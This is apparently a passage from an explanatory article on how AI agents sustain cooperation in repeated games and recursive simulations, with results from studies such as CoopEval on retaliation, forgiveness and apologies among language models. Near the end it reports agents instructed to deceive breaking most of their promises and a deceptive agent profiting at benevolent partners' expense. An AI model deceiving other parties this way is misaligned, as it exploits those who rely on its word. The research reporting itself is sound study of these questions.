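1. With a fixed refusal probability, say 1 per cent, the device runs no simulation and the agents must act immediately.
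2. Otherwise, it simulates the whole situation, including the device itself, which may run a further simulation inside the first.
3. When the simulation ends, the agents see what every simulated pair below them did. Then they act.
4. Only the actions of the real agents, at the top, affect anyone's payoff.

The refusal probability keeps the chain of simulations from going on forever. If it is 1 per cent, the device runs 99 nested simulations on average. The innermost pair acts first and the real pair last. No agent can tell from what it sees whether it is real.

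A single simulation with no further simulations inside it would not sustain cooperation, because agents who had watched it would know that they were real and would defect, as in the last round of a finitely repeated game.

Recursion makes the one-shot game strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. If *r* is the refusal probability, the real agents see exactly *k* simulations with probability *r*(1 − *r*)ᵏ. In a repeated game with discount factor δ, the round after *k* earlier ones has weight (1 − δ)δᵏ in the average payoff. The two expressions are equal when δ = 1 − *r*, so a refusal probability of 1 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99.

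Suppose both agents use grim trigger, and one has seen nothing but cooperation. It is real with probability *r*, however many simulations it has seen. If it is real, defecting gains it 1. If it is simulated, everyone above it will defect, and its real payoff will fall from 2 to 0. It therefore cooperates if

*r* × 1 ≤ (1 − *r*) × 2,

which means that *r* can be at most 2/3. This is the familiar condition that δ must be at least 1/3.

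The folk theorem also carries over, including its unfair equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues describe a grim trigger that requires one agent to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. With a refusal probability of 1 per cent, the exploited agent's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would be about 1.69 and the other's about 2.10. The exploited agent accepts because its payoff from refusing would be 0.

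The equivalence also implies that renegotiation is as much of a problem here as in ordinary repeated play. The offence caused no real loss, while the punishment might, but past losses do not matter in an ordinary repeated game either. The agents could avoid renegotiation by using the repentance punishment one level further up.

Limiting the number of simulations brings back the problem of a known last round. If the device never runs more than three simulations, agents who have seen three know that they are real. They defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and by backward induction, so do agents who have seen fewer.

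The method also depends on the agents being unable to recognise a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider this assumption realistic in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each give a program to a trusted third party, who simulates the programs together and then donates to charity whatever amounts the top-level programs choose. If the programs instead had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing replicas of the banking systems.

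### Six language models and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared repetition with several forms of commitment. It tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

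Under repetition, the same players met again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With Nash reversion, full cooperation in these games requires a δ of between 0.25 and 0.63, so 0.8 was enough in theory. The alternatives were:

- **Reputation.** Players met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. In the fuller version they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.
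- **Mediation.** Players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. The plan could depend on who else had done so.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments to each other that depended on their actions.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

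| Mechanism | Average across all match-ups | After selection for success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, but with repetition, the models that remained cooperated with each other almost perfectly. The simulation included only the six models, so it did not test whether a new, more exploitative strategy could invade.

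Contracts and mediation did better at first partly because the players needed only one good proposal among them. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The experiment also enforced contracts perfectly and at no cost, and guaranteed that mediators would follow their plans. Outside a laboratory, someone has to provide that enforcement, whereas repeated play requires no commitments.

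Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms in the table can support cooperation in equilibrium, mostly with variants of grim trigger, but always defecting is also an equilibrium. The large differences in scores therefore came from how well the models used each mechanism.

Changing the continuation probability δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to the effect of repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger is an equilibrium of that game whenever δ is at least 0.5, and it is risk-dominant at both of these values and at the original one, so theory and the human experiments both give reason to expect cooperation in all three cases. The similar results therefore do not show that the models ignore the future.

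### Whether language models retaliate and forgive

We cannot tell from a model's high score whether it would punish a defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early models differed widely. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when opponents defected rarely, while GPT-4 defected permanently after an opponent defected once.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) tested five small open models against generous and extortionate opponents. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated 49 percentage points less often after an opponent exploited them than after mutual cooperation. Ordinary instruction-following models cooperated 7 points more often after being exploited, so they did not punish exploitation.

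The reasoning models had a different weakness, which was that they often calculated the expected payoff of the current round alone and defected. Jung and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder that the best choice in a single round may not bring the highest total. Qwen3-8B then distinguished much better between generous and extortionate opponents, and the gap between its cooperation rates with them rose from 53 to 80 points. The instruction-following models did not improve.

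Switching between actions can look like retaliation even when it isn't. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that without messages, two of their four small models switched actions in nearly every round. They did so even in a game where one action was always better, and both players often switched together, which two tit-for-tat players would not do.

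Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising character in different formats, such as plain prose and a bulleted list. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the format alone changed cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models in CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues used a standard prompt format throughout, so CoopEval's comparisons between mechanisms are more reliable than its absolute scores, but another format might change the comparisons too.

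Instructions about attitude also have large effects. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote whole strategies for the game. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other less than 1 per cent of the time, while its cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41 per cent of the time.

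### Apologies, compensation and pardons

Language models can offer each other a pardon in a sentence, at almost no cost, which could weaken threats such as grim trigger.

The closest test comes from Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, let each decide whether to apologise, showed each the other's decision and message, and then asked both for one more action. When one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised, the two cooperated at these rates:

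| Model | Offender cooperates | Injured party cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

In at least half the cases with Gemini, the offender cooperated while the injured party defected. This fits the repentance punishment, but the experiment stopped too early to distinguish it from tit for tat.

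In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on part of the other's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini offenders did this, but not when Claude or Mistral offenders did. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation may therefore have replaced retaliation. The agents chose whether to apologise and take on part of the penalty, so these associations do not establish the effect of either action.

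Ufeoshi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents almost always apologised after mutual defection and then almost always cooperated. Such agents would probably not sustain mutual defection as a punishment for long. But the study had no comparison group of agents that could not apologise, and the agents had not agreed beforehand to use mutual defection as a punishment.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared play with and without messages. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds, and random errors reversed one action in ten. Among agents whose instructions included no hidden motive, messages raised the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9 to 22 per cent. These agents also cooperated more overall with messages, so easier forgiveness did not undermine cooperation. Cooper and Kühn's experiment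 with people had a similar result.

Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Their partners therefore had reason to distrust an offer to resume cooperation, and this distrust may keep them from calling off a punishment too easily.

The claim that easy renegotiation would weaken deterrence between AI agents is still an inference. To test it, researchers would have to let agents agree on a punishment, wait for an offence, and see whether offences were more common when the agents could cancel the punishment.

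### What repetition needs from AI agents

Repeated play can replace commitment only if agents keep lasting identities, give enough weight to future payoffs, can observe one another's actions, and do not know which round will be the last.

AI agents are especially hard to identify over time because their owners can copy them, erase their memory or replace them. An offender that returns under a new name escapes punishment. In CoopEval's reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet, so a cheat could have gained by returning without a record. One remedy would be to attach the record to the owner, who lasts longer than any one agent.

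The future has to matter to the agent when it acts. An agent started for a single task may have no later rounds of its own, even if its owner will deal with the same partner for years. Its instructions then have to make it care about those later dealings, and the results of Jung and colleagues suggest that saying so explicitly may help.

Partners must also be able to see what an agent did and direct a punishment at it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a four-player game in which some players must maintain a resource that everyone shares, so a player cannot withhold the benefit from one cheat alone. When a deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones, messages raised its payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13, while the others' payoffs fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

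Language models vary in how they treat a known last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but did not defect in a round they knew was the last. By contrast, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection near the end of ten-round games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that cooperation commonly collapsed in the final round, with agents citing the end of the game as their reason.

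If agents get better at reasoning backwards from a known deadline, they could stop cooperating long before the last round. Their owners could keep the end uncertain or, where the deadline is fixed, use a contract or a refundable deposit.
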